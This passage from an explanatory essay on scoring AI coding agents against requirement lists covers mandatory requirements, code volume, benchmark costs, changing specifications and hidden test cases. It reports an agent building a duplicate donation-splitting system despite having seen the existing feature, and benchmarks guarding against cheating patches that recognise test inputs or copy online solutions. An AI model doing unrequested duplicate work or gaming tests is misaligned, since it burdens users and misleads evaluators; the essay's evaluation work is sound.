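| Checks on old behaviour passed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Time for a later change | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Human help | 2 answers, 30 minutes of review | 2 answers, 30 minutes of review |
| Agent's time and cost | 50 minutes, $8 | 50 minutes, $8 |
| Code added | 900 lines, of which 400 are tests | 900 lines, of which 400 are tests |
| Verdict | Usable, with three repairs to make | Not fit for release |

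The data-loss requirement has to be mandatory, because giving it more weight would not reliably lead to the right decision. If it counted five times as much as each of the others, the total weight would be 24, and fulfilment would lie between 15 / 24 = 63 percent and 17 / 24 = 71 percent. The program would still look mostly finished, although the shop could lose its records on the first day.

In this example, neither undecided requirement is mandatory. If one were, the overall verdict would also be undecided, and the shop should wait for an answer before releasing the program. The range also doesn't account for mistakes in the other 18 verdicts.

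### Code volume as a cost

The scorecard lists lines of code under costs because somebody has to review and maintain them. Extra lines earn no points, but they carry no fixed penalty either, because that would reward an agent for leaving things out. The line count is most useful for comparing solutions that meet the same requirements.

A larger solution is justified if the extra code meets a requirement that the smaller one misses, or if it makes faults easier to detect. In the scorecard, 400 of the 900 lines are tests, and removing them would make the program shorter but riskier to change. Some requests also need a lot of code. The median request in ExpertCrowd-SWE has 148 words, and the median expert solution changes 471 lines.

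Passing tests alone don't justify extra code. In one *sudo L7* task, a user of a charity app asked to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests, although the app already had this feature and the agent had come across the code for it. The project would have had two systems for the same job. The better response was to point out the existing feature and ask what else the user needed.

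FrontierCode limits how many lines or files a solution can change for some tasks. This can catch unrelated edits, but a limit based on one expert's solution may reject a longer solution that is equally good. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by having the task's author write a different, valid solution and checking that it passes.

### What such evaluations cost

FrontierCode's original 150 tasks each took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time. That adds up to over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Other benchmarks took less time. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of workplace tasks, took 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which grades web searches, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks, or about 8 hours each.

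Automation can greatly reduce this work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that turned records of programming sessions into tasks, with an average of 1.77 hours of automated work per task. Of 338 candidates, 242 passed its checks. It isn't clear that these tasks are as fair as ones a maintainer spent a week on. Writing checks for requirements is also difficult to automate. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks for 291 individual requirements at an average cost of $0.43 to $1.79 each. They detected 65 to 82 percent of violations, with false-alarm rates of 15 to 27 percent, so a person would still have to review the results.

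People also have to specify what they want. *BenchMeUp* (2026) had agents build four benchmarks from written descriptions and revised each description up to six times in response to feedback from AI judges.

The evaluation would also need a budget for its runs. The experiments in *SpecBench* (2026) took 2,046 runs and cost $38,904, or about $19 per run. Runs averaged about $51 with Codex and $3 with Claude Code, so the choice of agent can affect the budget more than the number of runs does.

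Most of this work is needed for benchmarks, which have to be fair to any agent and any solution. A company that checks one delivery needs only its own list of requirements, most of which it would have to work out anyway. For small projects, NASA suggests a spreadsheet and value-based tracing, which means spending the most effort on the most important requirements. The shop could trace the branch check and data loss carefully and simply look at the column names.

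### Incomplete and changing specifications

No list contains everything users want, so a score based on the listed requirements can overstate how well a solution meets the real ones. This is a serious limitation, but it affects test results even more, because tests usually cover only part of the list. Evaluators can reduce the problem by including unstated requirements that the agent could have discovered. ExpertCrowd-SWE allows tests for a convention that is visible in the project's code, but not for a fact that appears nowhere in it. If a reviewer later finds another discoverable requirement, evaluators should add it to the list and rescore every solution.

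Another objection is that people learn what they need while the software takes shape, but both standards and good practice allow a specification to change. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 has clauses on iteration and change management, and it defines a baseline as a formally approved version fixed at a particular time. NASA expects new requirements to emerge during design and programming. The team confirms that they are within the project's scope and then updates the matrix.

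An evaluator can therefore score each delivery against the baseline in force at the time. If the shop sees the first version, then withdraws 2 of its 20 requirements and adds 3, the evaluator scores the next delivery against 21 requirements. The first delivery's score stays the same because that version was never meant to satisfy the new requests.

This works well for one project but makes agents harder to compare, because users may ask for different things after seeing each agent's first version. With a fixed list, an agent gets no credit when its early version helps the user find a better idea, but it can still get credit for questioning a mistaken request. In 10 of the 60 *sudo L7* tasks, the request contains a false premise that the agent has to refute.

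### Whose preferences do the requirements express?

The person who writes the requirements may mistake a personal habit for a need. INCOSE's rule against prescribing solutions helps, as does asking which need each requirement serves. A more practical test is to run the evaluation on several correct solutions, all of which should pass. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that 35 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks came with alternative solutions that the grader had to accept. The other 65 tasks were less protected against the preferences of whoever wrote the requirements.

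Agreement between independent judges is further evidence that a criterion is clear. For *Trace2Eval* (2026), annotators revised their scoring instructions until they agreed closely, and a third person then reviewed their scores and reasons. In *sudo L7*, two software engineers agreed on 85 percent of 293 verdicts. That figure may be too high, because both engineers saw the verdict of three AI graders whenever the graders were unanimous. Judges may also agree because they share a preference, as when two maintainers of the same project both insist on a style that its users would never notice.

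Some preferences are legitimate requirements because maintainers have to work with the code. The evaluator should record who asked for each requirement and why, and make it mandatory only if breaking it would cause real harm. Readers who disagree with a requirement can then recalculate the score without it.

### When the specification becomes a target

Once a specification is public, developers may train agents to satisfy its requirements and neglect everything else. To limit this, the evaluator should hide the test cases and the reference solution but show the agent the requirements, because an agent can't reasonably meet requirements it has never seen.

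Benchmark makers already take several such precautions. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and stores the grader where the agent can't read it. For 30 tasks, it also checked that the grader rejected deliberate cheating solutions, such as patches that recognise the test inputs. FrontierCode also tries to pass its own tasks with lazy or wrong code. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 of FrontierCode gave zero to runs flagged for consulting online sources that contained the solution.

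Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret makes it harder for outsiders to check them, and OpenAI's audits found many faults even in tasks that were open to inspection. Publishing a sample is a reasonable compromise. ExpertCrowd-SWE released 24 tasks with their graders and results, but faults in the other 76 could still go unnoticed.

Evaluators also have to update their tasks as agents improve. When Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with a harder version, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 to 45.5 percent and Grok 4.7's from 47.6 to 28.6 percent. Evaluators should therefore state which version of the requirements each published score is based on.
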